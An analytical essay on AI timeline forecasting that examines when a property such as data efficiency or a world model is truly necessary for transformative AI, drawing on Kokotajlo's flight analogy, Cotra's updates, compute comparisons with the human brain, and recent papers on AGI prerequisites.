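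This common mistake is called the pendulum rocket fallacy. A weight on a string swings back because the string hangs from a fixed point. The rotors on Kokotajlo's craft are attached to its body, so when it tips over, their thrust tips with it. Gravity pulls on the centre of mass, so it doesn't turn the craft upright again, and more power would only make it crash faster. Small drones with several rotors fly well because they have sensors and a computer that adjusts the speed of each rotor many times a second.

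Kokotajlo added a correction to his essay and discussed the error again in a later review. He still endorsed the essay and was proud that he had guessed the key variable before seeing the data. But he regretted choosing an example that contradicted his point, and he said the embarrassment had made him take somewhat more seriously the hypothesis that "we are missing important insights". That response seems proportionate, because one bad example does not refute the engine data, but he did overlook the importance of control while arguing that power can substitute for insight.

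### Whether flight is a fair comparison

Flight is a single case among the things engineers have tried to copy from nature, and its outcome was known when Kokotajlo picked it. His early guess about power-to-weight ratio makes it less likely that he chose that variable to fit the graph, but he may still have chosen flight because it had gone well. He asked for a more thorough study of such cases and said that flight would be strong evidence for short timelines if it turned out to be typical.

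A forecaster also has to pick the right variable in advance, and nuclear fusion shows how that can go wrong. In 1978, physicists at Princeton heated a plasma to about 60 million degrees, roughly four times the temperature at the centre of the Sun. Someone who took temperature to be the key variable would have expected fusion power stations soon afterwards, but nearly half a century later none supplies electricity to a grid. The plasma also has to be dense enough and stay hot for long enough, and it has been very difficult to control. Physicists had known these requirements from theory since the 1950s, but nobody has a comparable theory of how much size and training produce a mind. We therefore can't be sure that size and training are the right variables for AI.

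Flight is also easier to define and test than transformative AI. The Wrights could measure lift and drag on a model wing a few inches long and use a formula to calculate the power they needed. They could also see within seconds whether a flight had succeeded. AI developers can measure how well a system does on a test, but they have no small-scale test of whether it would transform the economy. This difference weakens the comparison most for abilities that take months to assess, such as running a company, and much less for mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the answer.

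Flight evolved several times, and insects, bats and birds have very different wings, so people in 1890 could see that flight does not depend on a single design. We have only one example of human-level intelligence, so nobody could tell in advance how many other designs would work. This is a reason to be less confident in the precedent, but not to think that only one design works.

### Other attempts to match biology

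Nitrogen fixation fits the pattern of flight well. Plants need nitrogen but can't use the gas in the air, and certain bacteria convert it into ammonia at ordinary temperatures and pressures. Fritz Haber made ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen in 1909 using high pressure, heat and a metal catalyst, and the company BASF was producing it on an industrial scale by 1913. The process typically runs at 400 to 500°C and at well over 100 times atmospheric pressure. It now supplies the fertilizer for roughly half the world's food. Biologists did not determine the structure of the bacterial enzyme until 1992, and industry still has no large-scale process that works under such mild conditions. The ability to work under those conditions was the property X of nitrogen fixation, and industry did without it by using heat and pressure. BASF's chemists also had to test thousands of catalysts to find a cheap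 one that lasted.

Whether engineers have matched photosynthesis depends on which of its functions is compared. A typical crop stores about 1% of the sunlight that reaches it, while an ordinary solar panel turns more than 20% into electricity. But a leaf also makes sugar out of air and water, and the plant grows itself from a seed and repairs some of its own damage. No machine does all of this at close to the same price, so farmers still grow food in fields. Similarly, an AI system may far exceed people at a narrow version of a task while lacking something that the full job requires.

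Artificial hearts still lag behind natural ones. Surgeons implanted the first one intended to be permanent in 1982, and the patient lived for 112 days. More than forty years later, most people who receive an artificial heart are waiting for a donor heart. A natural heart beats more than two billion times in a lifetime while its cells keep replacing their own worn parts. A mechanical heart has to last without this self-repair and without causing blood clots or infections. Power was never the obstacle, because a resting heart delivers only a watt or two. A forecast that lasting artificial hearts would arrive once motors could match that output would already have been wrong by many decades.

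## What it takes to show that a property is necessary

In 1895 anyone could see that birds flap, soar and steer, but it was much harder to tell which of these a flying machine would need. It turned out to need steering but not flapping. A sceptic who says that transformative AI must have property X makes the same kind of judgment in advance. "Must" can mean at least three things here.

### Three meanings of "necessary"

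The strongest claim is that X is necessary in principle, meaning that no possible system could be transformative without it. For example, level flight requires an upward force equal to the craft's weight, whatever the craft's design.

A narrower claim is that the property is necessary for current methods, which train large neural networks on huge amounts of data. Other methods might not need it, just as a fixed-wing aeroplane has to keep moving forward to stay up but a helicopter can hover.

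A sceptic may also mean only that X is necessary until a certain date, so that nobody will be able to afford a transformative system without X before, say, 2035. For example, an aeroplane in 1903 needed an engine with roughly the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. By 1979, better materials and aerodynamics allowed a cyclist, whose ratio is far lower, to fly across the English Channel.

A conceivable design that works without a property is enough to refute the claim that the property is necessary in principle, even if building the design would cost more than the world earns in a year. To refute the claim that the property is necessary for current methods, the design must also be a network of roughly today's kind. To refute the claim that it is necessary for building transformative AI by a given date, someone must be able to pay for the design in time.

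Most arguments about timelines need to show only that a property is necessary for building transformative AI by a certain date. Someone who predicts that transformative AI will not arrive before 2035 can accept that a machine without the property might succeed in 2060. But a claim of this kind applies only up to that date, and it depends on a forecast of what developers will be able to spend.

### The argument from limited computing power

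Kokotajlo raised this last kind of necessity while discussing his essay with Shah, who expected transformative AI later than Kokotajlo did. He guessed Shah thought transformative AI would require human-level data efficiency. Shah did predict that neural networks would not reach that level. Shah trusted scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size and amount of training data, and thought evolution could have built in knowledge that a network has to get from data.

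Kokotajlo then noticed that his sketch of the sceptic's case was missing a step. A learner that needs more data also needs more computing power to train, and computing power will not grow enough in a short time to make up the difference. So transformative AI built soon must be data-efficient, even if transformative AI in general need not be. He thought this made the sceptic's job much easier, because the sceptic has to show only that efficiency will not improve soon, not that an inefficient learner could never do the work. Shah answered that this was part of why he started from computing power and scaling laws, because people can draw stronger conclusions when they reason from the bottleneck.

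How long poor data efficiency would delay transformative AI depends on how fast the affordable amount of computation grows. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of training examples, so a system that needs 100 times as many examples as a data-efficient one of the same size costs about 100 times as much to train. Suppose that developers could already afford to train the data-efficient system. Ajeya Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) keeps her earlier assumption that computing power per dollar doubles about every two and a half years. At that rate, and with no increase in spending, the inefficient system would become affordable in about 17 years. If spending also rose, so that the affordable amount of computation grew fourfold each year, it would take a little over three years.

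The estimate of what the inefficient system needs is just as important. Kokotajlo doubted that a useful system would need 10^15 weights and 10^15 data points, and thought that 10^13 of each might be enough, which would reduce the computation by a factor of 10,000. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed. In 2021 neither man would bet at ten to one against somebody matching GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, by 2030 with a hundredth of its training computation.

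The argument from limited computing power is sound, but its conclusion is about money. A property is necessary for transformative AI by a given date if the cheapest transformative system without it would cost more than anyone will spend by then. A sceptic who relies on this argument has to defend estimates of both the cost and the spending.

### How the description of X changes the claim

People often say that AI lacks memory, which can mean several things. The table gives three descriptions of what is missing.

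| Description of X | Do machines lack it? | Does transformative AI need it? |
|---|---|---|
| A hippocampus | Yes | Not if another kind of storage does the same job |
| Fast storage of new experience | They can save notes and files at once, but this does not change their weights | Probably, for long projects, though notes and files may be enough |
| The ability to do a job that lasts months | Only testing can tell | Yes, nearly by definition |

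People need the hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain, to form lasting memories of events. If the property that machines supposedly lack is a hippocampus, it is precise and clearly belongs to the brain, but it is easy to replace because a computer can record events on a disk. If the property is instead the ability to do a job that lasts months, it is hard to do without, because so much of the world's important work takes that long, but it is no longer specifically a property of the brain. A sceptic who says that AI cannot yet do such jobs may have a good reason to expect a delay, but hasn't shown what is missing or how hard it will be to supply.

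An argument can appear to meet the first condition by switching between these descriptions. For example, machines have no hippocampus, and AI cannot replace most workers unless it can handle long jobs. Both statements are true, but together they show nothing unless the hippocampus is the only way to do long jobs. A fair argument uses one description throughout, usually one like that in the middle row, where it is an open question both whether machines lack X and whether they need it.

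The term "world model" has the same problem. Many critics say that AI needs a world model, an internal representation that predicts how things will change and what an action will do. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds that researchers use the term for video generators, learned simulators and several other kinds of model. Even a system that only chooses actions can count as having an implicit one. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) lists seven components of a world model that a language model needs to act reliably in a complicated environment. It also notes that current systems often have parts of these already, scattered across their prompts, weights, databases, tools and control software. This makes the parts hard to inspect and update, but saying that a system lacks a tidy, explicit world model is a much weaker criticism than saying it has none.

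### When a substitute is good enough

A substitute for X only has to do X's job well enough for transformative work. It doesn't have to resemble X or be as elegant. Critics sometimes reject a substitute without applying this test. *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026) discusses a benchmark in which an agent has to work out the hidden rules of unfamiliar games. The paper says that agents based on language models can largely solve it by writing small programs that simulate each game, but adds, "We believe that this is insufficient for AGI" (artificial general intelligence). That may be right, since the benchmark doesn't require an agent to keep track of a large world that changes over a long time. But a simulation in a separate program is still a way of predicting the world, and the critic needs to name some transformative work for which it would fail.

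The dispute over lasting learning depends partly on what counts as the learner. A survey, *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), calls continual learning (acquiring lasting new skills during use without losing old ones) "an unavoidable part of the path" to AGI. It also describes a rival route, in which a model with fixed weights uses stored memories, saved skills and other tools, and says that this whole system is increasingly the thing to study. If the whole system can count as the learner, it is easier to believe that continual learning is necessary but harder to maintain that AI lacks it. If only changes to the weights count as learning, AI plainly lacks continual learning during ordinary use, but the claim that it is necessary needs a much better defence.

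Something could be an obstacle to AGI without being an obstacle to transformative AI. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) name poor data efficiency and the cost of computing among the reasons why larger language models alone are unlikely to produce AGI. They then propose "societies" of small specialist models, with another model directing questions to the right specialist. Such a society might provide many of the practical benefits that people expect from AGI, even if no single system in it is an AGI. The proposal is still mostly a plan, so it does not show that such a society would work.

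### One workable route is enough

A property X is necessary for transformative AI only if every way of building it without X fails. Refuting ten proposed ways does not establish this if an eleventh works. Suppose there are five ways to build transformative AI without X, each with a 10% chance of success. If the chances were independent, the probability that at least one succeeds would be 41%. They are probably not independent, since the same difficulty could block several of them, so the true figure lies between 10% and 41%. A sceptic who finds each way implausible can therefore still be too confident that all of them will fail.

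AI that only automates AI research could be one of these routes. When Cotra wrote her original report, she imagined that a transformative model would have to do almost everything a person can do by working remotely, and she thought it would be important for the model to learn new skills from little data. By 2022 she had changed her mind about both. It now seemed enough to her to automate most tasks in machine-learning research and engineering, so that AI progress became many times faster. The resulting systems could then automate the rest of science.

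In her deliberately simplified example, people would need ten years to work out how to train an AI scientist, but only one year if they had AI developers that made the field ten times faster. Those AI developers would not have to be good at everything. AI development also suits a data-inefficient learner unusually well, because it can learn from a great deal of code, including companies' private code. Much of the reasoning behind a program is also visible in the program itself, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimenting behind it.

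Cotra had seen little evidence since her first report that efficient learning was becoming easier to achieve. She still expected AI to learn efficiently eventually, but probably after inefficient coding models had greatly accelerated AI research. So she had dropped the claim that efficient learning was necessary for the first transformative models without becoming more optimistic about how soon people could achieve it. She listed her reasons for expecting transformative AI sooner roughly in order of importance, starting with the idea that automating AI research might be enough, followed by the reduced need for efficient learning. Between the two forecasts, her probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%.

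Someone could object that a system that only speeds up AI research is not yet transformative, and that the system that eventually changes the world will still need X. X would then still be necessary, but the argument would have a problem with the second condition. If AI systems doing the research can find X much faster than people would have, the need for X causes less delay.

A better objection is that the research itself may require X. One reader of Cotra's post doubted that many small improvements to existing methods would add up to a new learning algorithm. This reader thought inventing one was much more like the open-ended work of other sciences, which Cotra hoped to postpone. Large training runs are also expensive, so a good researcher has to learn a lot from a few of them. If AI systems cannot do this, they may need data efficiency to do the very research that would produce it. Much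 depends on how far they can get with small experiments and quick tests. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 essay about software engineering, gives some reason to take the route seriously. Its author had come to think that AI at a given level of capability was more useful for AI research than he had expected, so he predicted faster progress that year.

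### Evidence from tasks, brains and failures

The most direct way to argue that a property is necessary is to argue that transformative work requires it. Kokotajlo did this in his sketch about data efficiency. Call centres and truck driving offer plenty of data, he wrote, but AI that did only these jobs would not be transformative. Transformative AI would manage corporations, lead armies or design new chips. An AI that learned slowly would take so long to gain experience of such work that its skills would be out of date, or it would make many expensive mistakes while learning.

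This reasoning starts from the tasks to be done, so it avoids the mistake of assuming that a machine needs whatever a brain has. Its weakness is that it assumes the machine will learn in a particular way. A person has to learn to run a company mostly within one career. If ten thousand copies of an AI system each ran a small firm for a year, they would collect ten thousand years of experience, provided developers could combine what the copies learned. Developers could also train the system on records of other people's decisions, or in simulations. An analysis of tasks is convincing only when it covers such alternatives, and nobody can be sure of having thought of them all.

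Researchers can also remove a property and see what stops working. In 1953 a surgeon treated Henry Molaison's epilepsy by removing much of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new events, although he still did well on intelligence tests and could improve at new physical skills. His case is strong evidence that the human brain needs a hippocampus to form such memories. It doesn't follow that a computer needs one, just as bats can fly without feathers even though birds can't.

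The same caution applies to artificial networks. If deleting part of a trained network lowers its performance, the network had come to rely on that part, but a network trained without it might have found another way to do the task. Removal is more informative when the ability survives. In 2014 doctors in China reported on a 24-year-old woman who had no cerebellum, the structure at the back of the head that normally contains most of the brain's nerve cells. She had trouble with balance and speech, but she was married and had a daughter. A person can evidently do a great deal without most of the usual nerve cells.

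A third kind of evidence comes from evolution. When unrelated animals evolve the same solution, this is evidence about what works under biological limits, but machines may not need that solution. For example, all four groups of animals that evolved powered flight did so by flapping, yet aeroplanes fly without it. The animals had to build their wings from living tissue and move them with muscle, and none could grow a propeller.

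Differences between animals can be more useful than similarities. Octopuses remember well without a hippocampus, using other parts of a brain that evolved separately from ours. This suggests that memory is important to intelligent animals, but that no particular brain structure for it is. A property shared by brains and artificial networks would be more likely to be necessary than one shared only by animals, because artificial networks don't have the limits of living tissue.

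Repeated failure by systems that lack X can also support the sceptic, as long as other explanations become less likely. Ideally, researchers would compare two systems that differ only in X and test whether adding it removes the failure. Success would show only that X is one way to fix the problem. To show that it is the only way, they would also need to see serious attempts at other fixes fail. If many well-funded teams try and make no progress, X is more likely to be necessary for current methods, but their failures are much weaker evidence about methods that nobody has tried.

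### What a formal proof can establish

A proof covers every system that satisfies its assumptions, including systems nobody has tested. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can reliably achieve goals with several steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment.

The agent lives in an environment with a finite number of states. Each action leads to each possible next state with some fixed probability, and a world model is an estimate of these probabilities. The agent receives a goal of up to n steps. Its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, so δ measures how far it may fall short.

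The proof extracts the model by giving the agent choices between two incompatible goals. Imagine an agent that can press a button which sometimes turns on a light. It may aim for the light to come on at most three times in ten presses, or for it to come on more often than that. A competent agent picks the likelier goal, so its choice carries information about how often the button works. By varying the goals, an observer can estimate the probability from the choices alone. If the true probability is p, the error of the estimate is at most

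√[2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For an event that happens half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 11 percentage points of the true probability when n is 51, and within about one point when n is 5,001. Longer goals therefore require a more accurate model. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action needs no model.

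They then tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents did not meet the theorem's assumption, because each failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

The original theorem assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes both assumptions and shows that less general agents must also contain a world model. Neither result depends on how the agent works or was trained, so a world model is necessary in principle, at least for agents that are competent in the required sense.

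The theorem gives little support to the argument that transformative AI is far off because language models have no world model. It allows the model to be implicit in the agent's choices, and it does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. Any system that becomes good enough at long tasks will have a world model in this sense, whether or not its developers set out to build one, so the proof weakens the case for the second condition even as it establishes the first. A sceptic can still use Richens and colleagues' conclusion that training such an agent must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment. That could take a long time where the environment is complicated and hard to predict.

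*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that the definition of reasoning shouldn't include a world model, because this confuses the information a system has with the computation it performs. How much a system has to model depends on the task. Mathematics, formal logic and many programming problems have explicit rules, so a system can reason about them without first learning how the physical world behaves.

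A proof's relevance also depends on its definitions. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) derives limits on AGI from a set of axioms and concludes that success on one range of tasks does not extend to generality over all possible ranges. It therefore says that timelines for AGI in that unrestricted sense have no formal meaning. But a transformative system only has to be good at enough of the work that people need done, and the result does not rule out such a system.

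### Lists of prerequisites

Researchers have recently published many lists of what general intelligence requires, and some make their items necessary by definition. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues count a system as fully general only if it matches a well-educated adult in ten broad abilities, taken from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence. One of the ten is storing long-term memories, tested partly by remembering the gist of stories and films. The definition reasonably measures resemblance to human ability, but it cannot show that AI must remember films to transform the economy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the systems tested under this definition do not qualify as AGI, because they have serious weaknesses alongside great strengths. A machine with such a profile could still be transformative.

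The way such a list combines its scores can also hide an assumption about necessity. Hendrycks and colleagues take the ordinary average, so a system with nine perfect scores and a zero for memory gets 90%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that this overstates the competence of a system that is missing an essential ability. Multiplying the scores would give the same system zero. The ordinary average assumes that strengths elsewhere can make up for a lack of any ability, while multiplication assumes that every ability is indispensable, and neither formula shows which assumption is true of a given job.

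Google DeepMind's list, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), also divides general intelligence into ten faculties, taken from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, but it comes with a more modest claim. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, a post about this work, Burnell and Kelly (2026) say only that they hypothesize that these abilities will be important. Citing the list as proof that AI needs all ten overstates their claim.

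Other lists simply assert that their items are necessary. *Situation Perception* (2026) says that AGI needs to predict the consequences of actions, compress experience into lasting memories and learn actively, as infants do. Infants show only that this is one way to become intelligent. In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) says that anything bridging the gap between narrow and general AI must have three properties. He grants that large models do extremely well on the first, handling a wide variety of tasks. Another is the ability to change one's own structure to suit a problem. Kriuk complains that a large language model facing a problem better suited to a decision tree (a simple branching set of rules) does not turn into one. But it can write a program that builds a decision tree and then use the result. Unless he can explain why that is not enough, he has described a difference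 between designs rather than a requirement for general AI.

Bakshi (2026) makes the most serious attempt to argue for necessity, in *What General Intelligence Requires*. He started with 30 possible requirements and reduced them to 23, using evidence from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. To stay on the list, an item must be something that any general intelligence would need, not just a feature that humans happen to have, and at least two independent fields must support it. Bakshi admits that humans are the only example of general intelligence we can study. He examines only six of the requirements in depth and describes the other 17 as candidates.

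Bakshi's test addresses the right question, but the evidence does not always settle it. Two fields can agree about an item because both study people, just as a zoologist and a fossil hunter could have agreed that flying animals flap without showing that flight requires flapping. Bakshi also uses multiple realizability, the idea that different mechanisms can perform the same function, to argue that his requirements are separate, so that progress on one does not bring progress on the others. But the same idea is equally a reason to expect substitutes for the brain's mechanisms, because a function that many mechanisms can perform does not depend on the brain's.

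Bakshi's requirements also concern general intelligence, which is a higher bar than transformative AI. One is symbol grounding, meaning that a system's words must connect to things in the world and not only to other words. Part of his case is that a system without it could not be a witness in court or a party to a contract. But a company that uses an AI system to design a drug can sign the contracts itself.

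## What it takes to show that a property will not come soon

Someone who has shown that transformative AI needs a certain property still has to show that researchers will be slow to supply it. Flight control was necessary for aeroplanes, but pilots had it within about a decade of having good enough engines. Forecasting how long research will take is hard because nobody can describe in advance the discovery that would prove the forecast wrong.

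### The usual reasons to expect a long wait

Kokotajlo sketched a good argument that data efficiency will not come soon, using three claims that he made up and had not checked. They would persuade him if they were true, but some seemed false to him. The first is that researchers have tried for decades to make machines learn as efficiently as people, without success. The second is that networks learn from less data as they grow, but on the present trend, networks a few orders of magnitude larger would still fall short of people. The third is that evolution took so long to produce efficient learners that repeating its search would probably be impractical for engineers. People use the same reasons to argue that other properties will take a long time.

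A record of failure is evidence that a problem is hard, but its strength depends on whether we count years or effort. If we know only that every attempt so far has failed, a rule of thumb based on the work of Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance of success in a coming period at roughly

new effort ÷ (past effort + new effort)

If 50 years of steady work have failed, the chance of success in the next five years is 5 ÷ 55, or about 9%. If effort instead doubles every two years, the next five years will contain 4.7 times as much effort as the whole past, and the chance rises to 82%. That figure isn't a literal estimate, because researchers try the easy ideas first and often repeat one another's work. But when a field grows this fast, the next few years may contain more effort than the decades of failure before them.

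Extending a trend can show that making networks larger will not be enough to give them the property. Suppose a network needs 1,000 times as much data as a person, and making it ten times larger halves the amount it needs. Closing the gap would take ten such increases, which would make the network ten billion times larger. No developer could pay for that. But a trend measured on one kind of network may not hold for another. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), cites a 2020 study of scaling laws that compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The two follow different curves, so a forecaster who had extended the LSTM's curve would have been too pessimistic about language models.

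Evolution's long search is even weaker evidence, because most of it had nothing to do with intelligence. Byrnes adds that the instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, which holds less than a gigabyte of information, and that not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. This limits how complicated the brain's basic design can be, but doesn't show that the design is easy to find, since even a short password can take a very long time to guess.

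### Search, size and ingenuity

Kokotajlo gave three ways researchers might get X soon after they have the size and the training time. One is to let computers search for it. Evolution makes random changes and needs an animal's whole life to test each one, whereas engineers can measure the ability they want and abandon a poor design after a few minutes.

Automated search has had some success. In 2020 a Google project called AutoML-Zero started with empty programs and basic mathematical operations and rediscovered small neural networks that learn by backpropagation. In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to a program and a computer tests them. It sped up some of the software that trains Google's Gemini models, which reduced their training time by 1%. But AutoML-Zero's result was already known, and AlphaEvolve's was a small improvement to an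 existing method. Search also depends on tests that need little compute. If X has no visible benefit until a network has trained for months at full size, then testing a thousand designs takes a thousand full training runs.

Kokotajlo thought that size was arguably more important than search, because more designs work when there is size and training to spare, and researchers then need less insight to find one. He accepted that enlarging a bad design does not make it work. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine, for example, would have stayed on the ground even with an engine 100 times as powerful. But if the problem is too hard at the scale of the brain, researchers can try again with ten times the weights and ten times the training, and repeat this if they fail.

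Each repetition, however, requires about 100 times as much computation, because the weights and the training both increase tenfold. If the computation developers can afford grows fourfold each year, they have to wait a little over three years for one repetition and nearly seven for two. Relying on size could therefore still mean a delay of several years.

Researchers can also use their own ingenuity and borrow from biology. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described cells in a cat's visual cortex that respond to edges at particular angles. Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in an artificial network in 1980, and a network of the same family won an important image-recognition contest in 2012. Borrowing from biology took half a century to produce this result, partly because researchers had to wait for enough data and computing power. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced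 in 2017, owes little to the study of the brain and more to researchers' ingenuity.

### Whether small failures predict large ones

Kokotajlo's sketch gives a further reason to take past failure seriously, which is that nothing suggests a network has to be as large as a human brain to learn from little data. On this argument, if researchers could not make small networks learn efficiently in several decades, they should not expect to make large ones do so in just one more decade.

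Whether this step works depends on X, and animals offer a rough test. A honeybee has fewer than a million nerve cells, yet it learns within a few visits that flowers of a certain colour contain sugar. So if an artificial network cannot learn that quickly, its small size is not a good explanation, and the failure suggests that the method is at fault. (Bees also start life with a good deal built in by evolution, which accounts for some of what looks like fast learning.) But if X is an ability that only animals with large brains have, such as planning a project that takes months, the failure of small networks is very weak evidence about large ones.

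Language models have already gained one ability by growing larger. In 2020 OpenAI found that GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, could often pick up a task from a few examples in its instructions. Smaller versions benefited much less from the examples, and OpenAI had not added a special mechanism for this in-context learning. A critic in 2018 could have said truthfully that no language model could do this, but would have been wrong to expect a long wait. Sceptics have a better case when they point to the amount of training data that networks need, because that gap between networks and brains has persisted even though networks have grown a great deal.

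### Whether AI has reached the required scale

If the largest networks are still far smaller than the brain, their failures are not yet evidence against Shorty. The usual check compares the computation in a training run with the computation in a human lifetime. For the brain's side of the comparison, Joseph Carlsmith estimated the computing power needed to match the brain in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for Open Philanthropy. One of his methods starts from the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Each passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second, and imitating a signal might take one to 100 basic arithmetical operations. Multiplying these figures gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right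 software, which he warned might be very hard to write.

Cotra used this figure for one part of her forecast, as Byrnes explains in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021). Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a childhood and youth come to

10^15 operations per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 operations

The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, mostly in 2022. It estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 to train Grok 4, which was released in 2025. The table compares both estimates with several versions of the milestone.

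| Assumption about the brain | Operations in 30 years | GPT-4's training | Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 per second | 10^22 | 2,000 times as much | 50,000 times as much |
| 10^15 per second | 10^24 | 20 times as much | 500 times as much |
| 10^17 per second | 10^26 | one fifth | 5 times as much |
| 10^15 per second, and AI needs 1,000 times more | 10^27 | one fiftieth | half |

The last row reflects Cotra's own adjustment. She expected AI to use computation about 1,000 times less efficiently than the brain, partly because artificial networks already needed far more data than a person. She also drew on a comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts, in which the artificial versions took roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to make and 10 to 1,000 times as much to run.

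Byrnes objected that this counts the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith had already converted the work of nerve cells into computer operations, and a computer performing 10^15 of them per second would use perhaps 10,000 times as much power as a brain. Byrnes thought AI could eventually need much less computation than the estimate, because a program can run the brain's method directly without imitating the cells. For example, a laptop multiplies two numbers in nanoseconds, but it would take vastly longer if it simulated every transistor in a pocket calculator. Cotra had in mind networks like today's, for which her factor is reasonable, whereas Byrnes's objection applies to an algorithm that learns as efficiently as the brain does.

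On the central estimate, AI had passed the milestone by 2022 and exceeded it by nearly three orders of magnitude by 2025. The "few years" that Shorty allowed for working out the details are starting to run out. On Cotra's version, Grok 4 fell short by a factor of two, and the largest training runs have probably passed the milestone only since then.

Counting weights instead of operations gives a different answer. Kimi K2, a large model that the Chinese company Moonshot published in 2025, has about a trillion weights (10^12), which is 100 to 1,000 times fewer than the brain has synapses. Such a small network can use so much computation because it trains for so long. The computation is roughly

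6 × number of weights × number of training examples

where an example, for a language model, is a piece of text about the length of a short word. A network with a trillion weights that trains on 30 trillion pieces uses about 2 × 10^26 operations. If each second of a person's first thirty years counts as one example, the network has had 30,000 times as many.

Developers could reverse these proportions. A network with 10^14 weights and only 10^9 examples would need just 6 × 10^23 operations, which companies have been able to afford for years. They don't build one because it would probably perform badly. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that a language model makes the best use of computation when it is trained on about 20 pieces of text per weight. By that ratio, a network with 10^14 weights would need 2 × 10^15 pieces and 1.2 × 10^30 operations, or 2,400 times what Grok 4 took. Even if the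 number of operations companies could afford grew fourfold every year, it wouldn't reach that level until about 2031. The brain-and-lifetime milestone might therefore be four years in the past or several years in the future, depending on how we measure size and training.

### Yudkowsky's objection to biological comparisons

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, thinks that forecasters should not use such milestones at all. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argued that brains and computers use their resources so differently that we cannot infer what one needs from a figure for the other. He parodied the method by pointing out that nobody would have predicted that human-level AI would arrive as soon as engineers could supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts.

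Yudkowsky also argued that the amount of computation AI needs is not fixed and falls as researchers find better methods. Depending on how much they understand, researchers might succeed with much less computation than the brain uses or fail with much more. His example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs about 10^13 operations per second and predicted human-level AI for around 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in about 2000, but human-level AI did not follow in the next decade.

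This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the table above to predict a date, since AI researchers have no equivalent of the formula the Wrights used to calculate how much power they needed. The objection doesn't help the sceptic either, because a delay that starts at the milestone is no easier to date than the milestone. Yudkowsky did not expect a long wait, and he leaned towards earlier dates than Cotra's.

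The comparison still has a more modest use. People become intelligent with the computation their brains perform in a few decades, so that amount must be enough for a learner with the right starting design. Once developers can afford several times as much, a lack of computing power no longer fully explains what AI cannot do. Either the design or the training must be at fault, and the sceptic and Byrnes agree on this.

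### An algorithm that could arrive suddenly

Byrnes believes AI still lacks a learning algorithm that the human cortex has, and he thinks it may arrive soon and with little warning. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. There are dozens of theories about what the layers do, but they contradict one another, and the simulations based on them have no practical use. People cite this kind of ignorance as a reason for long timelines. Byrnes expects it to end when someone discovers something fairly simple.

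He thinks the new algorithm would need very little computing power. In *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that training it would take less than a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4, or about 2 × 10^22 operations. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, at about 10^15 operations per second each, could do that in a little over three weeks. He does not defend the guess in the essay. If the guess is right, the necessary hardware has existed for years, and nobody will be able to predict the breakthrough by watching data centre construction.

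Byrnes also expects the last stage of development to be short. He estimates that it would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years, to get from a system that seems irrelevant to one that far surpasses people. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing. A system that learns as the brain does would have to learn from scratch, like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting such a system to do anything impressive would be most of the work, and whatever brought it to the human level would soon take it further.

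An obvious reply is that if such an algorithm existed, someone would have found it by now. Cotra made a similar point in her forecast. She gave the human-lifetime estimate a weight of only 5% because companies could easily have afforded a training run of that size, and none had produced transformative AI. Byrnes answered that companies cannot run an algorithm that nobody has invented. He conceded that valuable technologies rarely appear long after they become possible, though some do, such as wheeled suitcases.

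In 2025 Byrnes compared the missing algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Nobody had found a proof, despite a $1 million prize, but it might still turn out to be elegant. A proof made with AI settled the question in November 2026. Anyone who had argued in 2025 that 166 years of failure meant many more years of waiting would have been badly wrong. The proof also somewhat weakens Byrnes's prediction that language models will be only a helpful tool, like a search engine, in finding the new algorithm. However, mathematicians know exactly what a proof has to establish, while nobody has an equally exact description of the algorithm Byrnes has in mind.

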